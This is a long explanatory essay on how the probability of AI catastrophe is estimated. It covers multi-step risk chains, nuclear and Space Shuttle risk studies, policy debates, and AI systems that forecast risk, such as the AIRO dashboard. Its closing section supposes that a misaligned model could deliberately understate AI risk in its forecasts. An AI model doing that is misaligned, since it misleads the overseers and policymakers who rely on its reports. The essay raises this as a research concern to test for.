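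Carlsmith accepts that these biases are possible, but points out that someone who estimates the total directly can overlook how many things have to go wrong. He also tried a version with only three steps, which gave 65% × 35% × 20% ≈ 4.6%. This is close to his first estimate, but the match is weak evidence because he already had that estimate in mind and was trying to be consistent.

The product is also too low because it omits some routes to disaster. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, even without strong incentives. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six steps. His figure also excludes people who use AI to seize power. If two other routes had independent risks of 3% and 2%, the total risk would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 10%, about twice the 5% risk from the first route alone.

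*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* argues that the question should be how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and that asking how to avoid a catastrophe leads people to give lower estimates of the risk. The two questions differ because a world that reaches 2070 unharmed may still be in danger after that.

Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by contrast, argues that averages overstate the risk when the probabilities in a chain are very uncertain, and its best estimate for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%. Suppose a disaster requires two steps that must both happen, and each is equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 90%. The average risk is 50% × 50% = 25%, but the possible values are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, so the true risk is probably below 10%. Bates's approach is useful for describing the uncertainty,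 but someone deciding whether to pay for protection should still use the 25%, because it includes the one case in four where the danger is very high.

### Fault trees

Engineers have more elaborate tools for calculating the probability of a disaster. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safety system and works back to the faults that could cause it.

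Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, and each fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 times. But if the pumps share a power supply that fails once in 1,000 times, both are lost about 11 times in 10,000. An analyst who forgot the power supply would underestimate the risk by a factor of 11, and adding a third pump on the same supply would hardly reduce it.

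In 2011 a single tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators at the Fukushima nuclear plant. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, calculates that if each generator had an independent 10% chance of failing in a year, the probability of 12 failing in the same year would be about one in 100 billion.

AI is harder to analyse this way. As Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, engineers can measure how often each part of a power grid fails, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also fail in ways that nobody anticipated, and its developer may retrain it after the assessment.

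Under their framework, assessors list what a system can do, what it knows and what it can access, then trace how each could lead to harm in society. They place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions. A software tool combines the results into a report card. The bands avoid false precision, but the uncertainty grows with every step on the path to harm. If assessors know the probability of each of four steps only to within a factor of ten, the product could span a factor of 10,000. There are also no AI catastrophes to check the totals against, so the best evidence about the method comes from other industries.

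### Reactors and space shuttles

In the early days of nuclear power, the US government relied on a poll of experts for the probability of the worst kind of reactor accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the experts put it at around one in a million per reactor per year, though officials admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

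The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) tried to calculate the risk of reactor accidents instead of relying on opinion. Sixty people spent three years on it and screened thousands of possible accident paths. They estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year), and said their probabilities could be off by a factor of about five.

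Raju counts eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors in the 15,247 reactor-years to the end of 2012, or one per 1,906 reactor-years. That is about ten times the study's rate and well outside its margin. If the three meltdowns at Fukushima count as one accident, the rate is one per 2,541 reactor-years.

This comparison is a little unfair, because the study covered only the water-cooled designs used in the United States. Chernobyl and two French reactors on Raju's list had different designs. American plants have had one core melt, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in more than 4,000 reactor-years. The study's rate implies about a 20% chance of at least one melt in that time, so the American record doesn't refute the study. The worldwide rate also depends on what counts as an accident. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* lists only three "significant" accidents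 in over 20,000 reactor-years. Reactors have also become safer. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* reports that the frequency of core damage in the US fell by a factor of five between 1992 and 2005.

The record is much harder to reconcile with some of the accident rates the industry later claimed, which are as low as one core-damage accident in ten million reactor-years. Those rates are mostly for newer designs, but Raju finds that even steady improvements in safety wouldn't explain the gap.

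The study's summary said the team was unlikely to have overlooked an accident that would significantly change the overall risk. A later NRC analysis listed several kinds of failure that engineers had understood less well in 1975, including faulty pump seals and faults with a common cause. It advised caution about any calculated frequency below one in 100,000.

Yet the study was useful for identifying how meltdowns could happen. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), by the agency's historian, recounts how outside reviewers praised the original study's method but called some of its calculations "indefensible", and the commission disavowed the study's summary. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. The study had identified small coolant leaks and operators' mistakes as important causes of meltdowns, and both contributed to the accident. The method then came back into use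 for finding weak points and deciding what to inspect. The NRC now combines the method's results with engineers' judgement.

The Space Shuttle is a clearer case of a bad number. Price (2023) recalls in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that NASA's managers said they were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million if the managers' figure had been right, and 39% if the engineers' figure had been.

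The day before *Challenger*'s last launch in 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, but managers with a schedule to keep overruled them. This is a reason to be suspicious of a low risk estimate from an AI company about to launch a product, however carefully its staff divided the risk into steps.

### What if the calculation is wrong?

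A calculated probability assumes that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it isn't. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, then:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million. There is a 0.1% chance that the report contains a serious mistake, and in that case the risk would be 1%. The total is:

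0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 11 in a million

Ten of those 11 come from the possible mistake. More detailed work on the original calculation would barely change the total unless it also made a mistake less likely.

A 0.1% chance of a serious mistake is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite estimates that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of cases. In a 1954 nuclear test, American physicists expected a yield of four to eight megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium.

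Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a 2017 work on the legal side of such fears, reports that one physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. An influential analysis of an earlier collider had put one of the dangers at less than two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. Others did find a flaw after the collider had run for five years, but correcting it lowered the estimated risk.

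Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning would not forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but they point out that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. A second, independent argument for safety also helps, because both arguments would have to fail.

The correction matters most for very low estimates. If there is a 10% chance that the superforecasters' product of 0.2% is based on a mistake, and the risk in that case would be 5%, the total rises to about 0.7%, more than three times the original figure. The same allowance would leave Carlsmith's 5% almost unchanged. For an estimate of 90%, the possibility of a mistake would usually be a reason to lower it.

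### Too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reject the use of such figures in government altogether. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, but there is no comparable group of events (a "reference class") for human extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics of large ones, but there is no accepted theory like this for AI.

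That leaves judgement. People might trust a forecaster with a good record, but on rare events, scores barely distinguish better forecasters from worse ones. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that even with the logarithmic score, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that someone who always gives the true probability is better than someone who does the same except that they never go below 1%. They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because of who chooses to work on AI.

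Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also about legitimacy. A government that wants to stop companies from releasing AI models openly owes them a reason they could reasonably be expected to accept, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a guess is good enough. They don't object to forecasts of AI's progress or economic effects, where forecasters can build up a track record.

These are good reasons not to treat 5% as a measurement, but they don't show that governments can avoid judging the risk. A government that does nothing is also acting on a view of how large the danger is. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader commented under their essay that it is hard to see how they can be confident about that if nobody can estimate the risk. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) argues that probabilities are useful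 even for rare or unique events. Hickman works for Metaculus and so isn't neutral, but it is hard to dismiss the argument that stated probabilities let people check later who was right about AI's progress.

Much of the dispute is about the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom. Price places it on anyone who wants to dismiss the danger, because wrongly ignoring an existential risk would do far more harm than wrongly worrying about one. Both principles are reasonable, and which matters more depends on the policy. A ban on open models, for example, needs a stronger justification than a requirement to report accidents.

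Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, thinks a single probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Suppose a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. The evidence directly supports only a 1/6 chance of a star, which Lohn calls "belief". Up to four sides could have stars, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6. Someone asked for a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. Similarly, a 25% forecast of an AI catastrophe could come from someone with plenty of evidence or from someone who knows almost nothing. Lohn wants policymakers to also ask experts how strong the evidence is that the disaster will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

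Experts' estimates of the probability of a disaster are difficult to combine. Suppose two independent experts assign 15% and 20% of their belief to a catastrophe. If they leave the rest unassigned because they don't know, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If they assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, it is only 3% or 4%, depending on the formula.

### Taleb and Tetlock on rare disasters

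Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, has a more basic objection to forecasting tournaments. In some fields, such as war and pandemics, a few extreme events do most of the damage, and a good record on ordinary questions may be worthless. In a 2022 paper, Taleb and colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade" and recommended extreme value theory, which uses the largest events on record to estimate the probability of even larger ones.

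Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments were never meant to measure such risks. The organisers mostly chose questions with probabilities between 10% and 90%, so that forecasters could learn quickly from the results. Tetlock and his colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly this happens.

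But Tetlock and colleagues also find a gap in Taleb's position. Taleb accepts that some warnings of disaster are frivolous, and separating these from serious ones requires at least a rough judgement of probability. Otherwise, anyone with a frightening enough story could block a new technology. Better forecasters also let a government be cautious with fewer false alarms. In an illustration based on tournament results, a government that wants to catch 84% of real threats must accept false alarms for 50% of harmless events if it relies on superforecasters, and 67% if it relies on ordinary forecasters.

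Each side is right about the other's weakness. A superforecaster's track record is little reason to trust an extinction probability such as 0.38%. But extreme value theory can't produce a better estimate, because it needs a record of large events and there have been hardly any in AI.

### When does the number matter?

Some decisions don't need a precise probability. Suppose that an AI disaster would cost $10 trillion and that estimates of its probability over the next decade range from 0.1% to 20%. For comparison, Carlsmith cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. A precaution that halves the risk is worth its cost if:

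probability × 0.5 × $10 trillion > cost

The table applies this to three precautions with invented costs:

| Precaution | Cost | Break-even probability | Worth it at 0.1%? | Worth it at 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits of AI developers | $2 billion | 0.04% | Yes | Yes |
| A one-year delay | $200 billion | 4% | No | Yes |
| A long ban | $2 trillion | 40% | No | No |

People whose estimates of the danger differ by a factor of 200 should still agree on the audits and the ban, because only the decision about the delay depends on whose forecast is right. But a precaution's effectiveness matters as much as the probability of disaster. If the audits removed only 5% of the risk, their break-even probability would rise to 0.4%, and the decision to adopt them would also depend on whose forecast is right.

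Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. The second condition is too strict. If the audits had no other benefits, they would fail it because they would waste money at zero risk, even though they are worth the money at every probability in the range. Home insurance would also fail this condition, but people buy it because the risk to their houses is not zero.

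The calculation becomes much more sensitive to the estimated risk when the possible loss is the whole of humanity. Suppose a precaution halves the risk of extinction, and society will pay $10 million for each of eight billion lives. At a risk of 0.1%, the precaution is worth up to $40 trillion. At one in a million, it is worth up to $40 billion, which is more than the audits would cost but less than the delay would. A government that rejects the delay because the risk is so small must be very sure of its estimate, and the correction by Ord and colleagues suggests such confidence would be hard to justify.

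Knowing the precise probability of a disaster isn't enough to decide on a precaution if people disagree about whether the precaution would help at all. If restricting AI development would make a disaster more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, a higher risk would be a stronger reason not to restrict it.

### Would other industries accept a 10% risk?

In the Delphi study, experts gave most of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, says in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks at that level as "intolerable".

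Such comparisons need the same unit on both sides. Price estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per ten million flights, and suggests this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. There are about 100,000 flights a day, so even that rate means several serious accidents a year. The 10% figure covers the whole world over five years, not a single flight or AI model.

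Nuclear regulators also set their limits for each reactor. Raju reports that the NRC's goals are less than one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years and less than one large release of radioactivity in a million reactor-years. If all of the world's roughly 440 reactors only just met these goals, there would be about a 20% chance of core damage somewhere within five years and about a 0.2% chance of a large release. A large release is closer to a catastrophe than core damage is, and by that standard 10% is about 45 times too high.

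The nuclear industry's safety record is worse than its goals. Carlsmith cites a figure of about $770 billion in 2021 dollars for the cost of Chernobyl, and the Japanese government estimates that Fukushima cost around $200 billion. Both exceed the Delphi study's financial threshold of $100 billion. Two such accidents in 70 years of nuclear power imply a probability of about 13% for any five-year period. Italy and Germany eventually closed their reactors, but most countries with nuclear power kept theirs.

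Thompson's claim is therefore doubtful for disasters that cost $100 billion but kill few people, since many governments have in practice tolerated a similar risk. It is much stronger for disasters that kill a million people, because no regulator would knowingly accept a 10% chance of one. The Delphi study's 10% is a single figure covering both kinds of disaster.

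## Can AI systems forecast these failures?

AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as accurately as skilled people do. They are faster and cheaper, so researchers can use them to produce far more forecasts of AI disasters than any human panel could supply. But nobody has shown that their accuracy extends to such rare and distant events.

### How an AI forecaster works

A forecasting system usually consists of one or more large language models and a program that directs them. Cassi AI's system, one of the most accurate, first breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries. It collects recent material and discards anything irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

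Suppose the question is whether a cyberattack will cause $1 billion of damage next year. The system might look up the largest past attacks, insurers' loss estimates and recent security reports. If three models produced estimates of 4%, 6% and 15%, a simple system would take the median, 6%. A more elaborate one might detect that the 15% came from a misread report and search again.

Many developers also correct the result for past errors. If a system's earlier forecasts were too close to 50%, its developer can push new ones towards 0% or 100%, for example by raising the odds to the power of 1.5, which turns 60% into about 65%. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus' research, reports that a correction of this kind improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016, a small but reliable gain.

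### Level with the professionals

The Forecasting Research Institute tests AI forecasters on ForecastBench, a continuing series of questions about the future. Half the questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 41% of the time. The test therefore found no clear difference, but it did not show that the two are equally accurate.

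Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same new questions. Wilson gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero is a tie:

| Season | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
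| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals' summer lead of 0.26 points has a p-value of 0.935, so it is about what we would expect if the two teams were equally good. But that p-value also implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either team could have a modest advantage. Four individual professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

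### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the ForecastBench result a week after the announcement. The company has a stake in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but several of its objections are sound. The human scores came from a single round in July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. AI systems have answered different questions since then, and the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its statistical adjustment for the difference in questions becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* relays another concern, that with new AI entries every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human score by luck.

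The Metaculus results largely resolve the complaint about old human scores, because both teams forecast at the same time and the bots couldn't see the professionals' answers. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus' earlier tournaments, in which the professionals led "by a large margin", but that lead has since nearly disappeared. The results are weaker evidence about teamwork, because Metaculus combines its professionals' forecasts by formula, which may not capture everything that people gain from arguing with one another. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

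Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems were copying market prices, which ForecastBench supplies with its market questions. One older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 527 entries and found that 442 were less accurate than the price they had received. None was demonstrably more accurate after adjusting for the number of entries tested. ForecastBench's own basic models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and copying the price scores about 71.

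The superforecasters also had the market prices, so this doesn't show that people were better. It matters more for AI disasters, where there is no well-tested market price to copy.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of AI-generated risk forecasts. It started with four models: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model does its own web research every week, then submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The headline figure is the median of the four forecasts.

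AIRO covers human disempowerment and catastrophes that kill at least 10% of humanity, whether from AI specifically or from any cause. It also covers lower total harm from epidemics, cyber incidents and misaligned AI. Economic damage can count in place of deaths here, so a threshold might be 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage.

The Forecasting Research Institute set the models' forecasts of 10 September beside the LEAP experts' answers to similar questions:

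| Catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

Subtracting the AI risk from the total leaves 2.5 percentage points for other causes by 2050 in AIRO and 2.2 in LEAP. This is approximate because the figures are medians, but it suggests that the models and the experts give similar estimates of the risk from war and disease, and that almost all of the difference between their forecasts is about AI.

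The models also forecast the highest score an AI system would reach on a capabilities index by March 2027. When each model assumed a score at the high end of its own forecast, its estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4. This would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

The institute cites the models' improving record on ForecastBench as a reason to take AIRO seriously. That record measures their general forecasting skill, not the accuracy of these particular forecasts. The comparison with LEAP can show that models and people disagree, but not which is right.

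### From ordinary questions to conditional ones

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now matches or beats the best people on ordinary questions, and asks how quickly its performance drops on other kinds. His first example is conditional forecasts. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on these, apparently because the models didn't fully understand the task. Experts told Alexander that the systems were probably still behind top superforecasters at conditional forecasting. AIRO's forecasts for faster AI progress depend on this skill.

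Forecasting the effect of a precaution is even harder. In the earlier example of calm and tense relations between the major powers, useless precautions seemed to halve the risk. An AI system could avoid this error by forecasting the calm and tense cases separately, because within each case the risk is the same with and without the precautions.

Ten such yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but feasible for a machine. The weakness is that someone has to think of the right factors. If nobody includes international tension, the forecasts won't show its effect.

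The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it out many times to observe the decision's effect. The test could show whether a system can distinguish causes from coincidences, though skill at a game with fixed rules may not carry over to politics.

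### Long trends and tiny probabilities

AI forecasters have built their records mostly on questions that resolve within months. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested models on quantities that grow ever faster but might suddenly change course, as in epidemics and financial bubbles. More capable models made worse forecasts, which is worrying because AI risk over several decades depends on whether fast growth continues. These models raised the top of their forecast range to follow the growth but left the bottom where it was. Yes-or-no scoring at common thresholds made the more capable models look better instead.

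If the same habit affects forecasts of AI, it could help explain why AIRO's figures are higher than LEAP's. But forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress itself. For example, Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. A model that followed the trend aggressively would have done well there, so it isn't clear whether to adjust AIRO's figures up or down.

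Brier scores barely penalize errors in very low probabilities, whether a person or a machine makes the forecast. If a system says 5% whenever the true probability is 0.5%, this tenfold error adds only (0.05 − 0.005)² ≈ 0.002 to its expected score. The gap between superforecasters and the best AI model on ForecastBench in October 2025 was ten times that amount.

Some methods that win tournaments could even make these forecasts worse. The correction that turned 60% into 65% would turn 0.1% into about 0.003%, a thirtyfold reduction based on experience with quite different questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* also reports that 38% of the prizewinning bots in an autumn 2025 tournament kept their forecasts within a set minimum or maximum. Such limits protect a bot from one disastrous mistake, but a bot with a minimum of 1% would give the same forecast for a 1% risk and a one-in-a-million risk.

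### Thousands of related questions

AI forecasters don't get tired, so researchers can ask them many related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. Suppose a model gives a 6% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI but only a 5% chance of a catastrophe from any cause. At those odds, a bettor could sell the model a bet that pays $1 if AI causes a catastrophe for six cents, and buy one that pays $1 if anything does for five cents. The bettor keeps the one-cent difference if there is no catastrophe. If AI causes one, the two payouts cancel out and the bettor still keeps the cent. If something else causes one, the bettor wins a dollar as well. A set of bets that guarantees a profit in this way is called a Dutch book.

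Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, had models forecast many related events in stock-market data, then measured how incoherent the forecasts were by calculating the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee against them. The incoherence was substantial. It grew when the events had more complicated logical connections, and irrelevant details could make it ten times worse. The method doesn't require knowing the outcomes, so researchers could apply it to forecasts of disasters in 2100.

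AIRO's headline figures pass the simple test, since its probability for AI never exceeds its probability for all causes. But the risk of AI catastrophe they imply rises surprisingly fast, from 0.01% in the first year to about 0.14% a year until the end of 2030, and then 0.29% a year until 2050. A fourteenfold jump after one year is possible if AI improves fast enough, but the dates in the questions may also be influencing the models' answers. Asking about each year separately would help show which explanation is right.

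Checking a model's forecasts for coherence can reveal errors, but coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate. A model could assign every disaster a tenth of its true probability and still be coherent, in that no combination of bets at its odds would guarantee a profit.

AI panels can also estimate the individual steps of a risk calculation. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) hid one AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking tasks and asked a panel of simulated experts to estimate it from the other agents' results. With GPT-5.1, the panel was off by an average of 4.5 percentage points. That is a small error, but estimating a missing result from similar known ones is much easier than estimating a step that has never happened.

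### Replaying the past

Researchers can also ask a model to forecast from a past date, which would give them results in minutes instead of years, but it is hard to keep later knowledge out. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that this knowledge can leak in many ways. For example, a model may have read about the outcome in training, or a search engine may return an article updated afterwards. Telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome doesn't work well.

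The choice of questions can also leak the answer. If a test includes only questions that have resolved, any question about whether something will happen by 2050 must have resolved "yes".

A fair test of whether a model could have forecast a past failure needs a model whose training ended before the forecast date and an archive of the information available then. This is feasible for recent AI incidents, but the strongest models usually have the most recent training data, which leaves only a short period to test them on. A test set in 1985 that asks about the Space Shuttle would require a model trained only on text from before that date.

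### One opinion from four models

AI forecasters learn from the human forecasts that researchers compare them with, so it can be hard to tell agreement from copying. Their training data probably includes years of argument about extinction, and AIRO's models can find newer surveys online. Those models forecast 6%, so they aren't simply repeating the 2% median of LEAP's experts, but they could still be blending it with higher figures from elsewhere.

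The models may also make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three older models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, versus 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Averaging the forecasts of four forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 reduces the typical error by only about 9%, versus 37% if the correlation is 0.2.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. AIRO selects the most capable models, and its first four came from two companies, so close agreement among them would be weak evidence that they were right. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that, in forecasting generally, a less capable model that makes different mistakes might add more than another model of the same kind. The same might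 be true of a fifth model for AIRO. But variety helps only up to a point. In Metaculus' summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots did much worse against the professionals than the ten best did.

### AI as a judge of AI

AIRO's models also estimate the danger from systems much like themselves. A developer might unintentionally lower its model's risk estimates by training it to be reassuring about the company's products. Training on decades of fiction about murderous machines could raise them. Most seriously, a misaligned model might understate the risk on purpose, which would make its forecasts least reliable when the danger was greatest.

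The published figures don't show an obvious company bias. Anthropic's Opus 5 gave the lowest probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050, 1.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the highest, 7.5%. But the median of the four models was 6%, so Anthropic's other model, Fable 5.1, must have given at least 4.5%, which is at least three times Opus 5's estimate.

Researchers could test whether a model favours its own developer by describing the same AI system to it twice, once as that developer's work and once as a rival's, and comparing the forecasts. This wouldn't detect a bias that applied to all AI. To detect that, they would have to collect many short-range forecasts of AI incidents and check whether models underestimate the likelihood of these incidents more than that of accidents in other industries.
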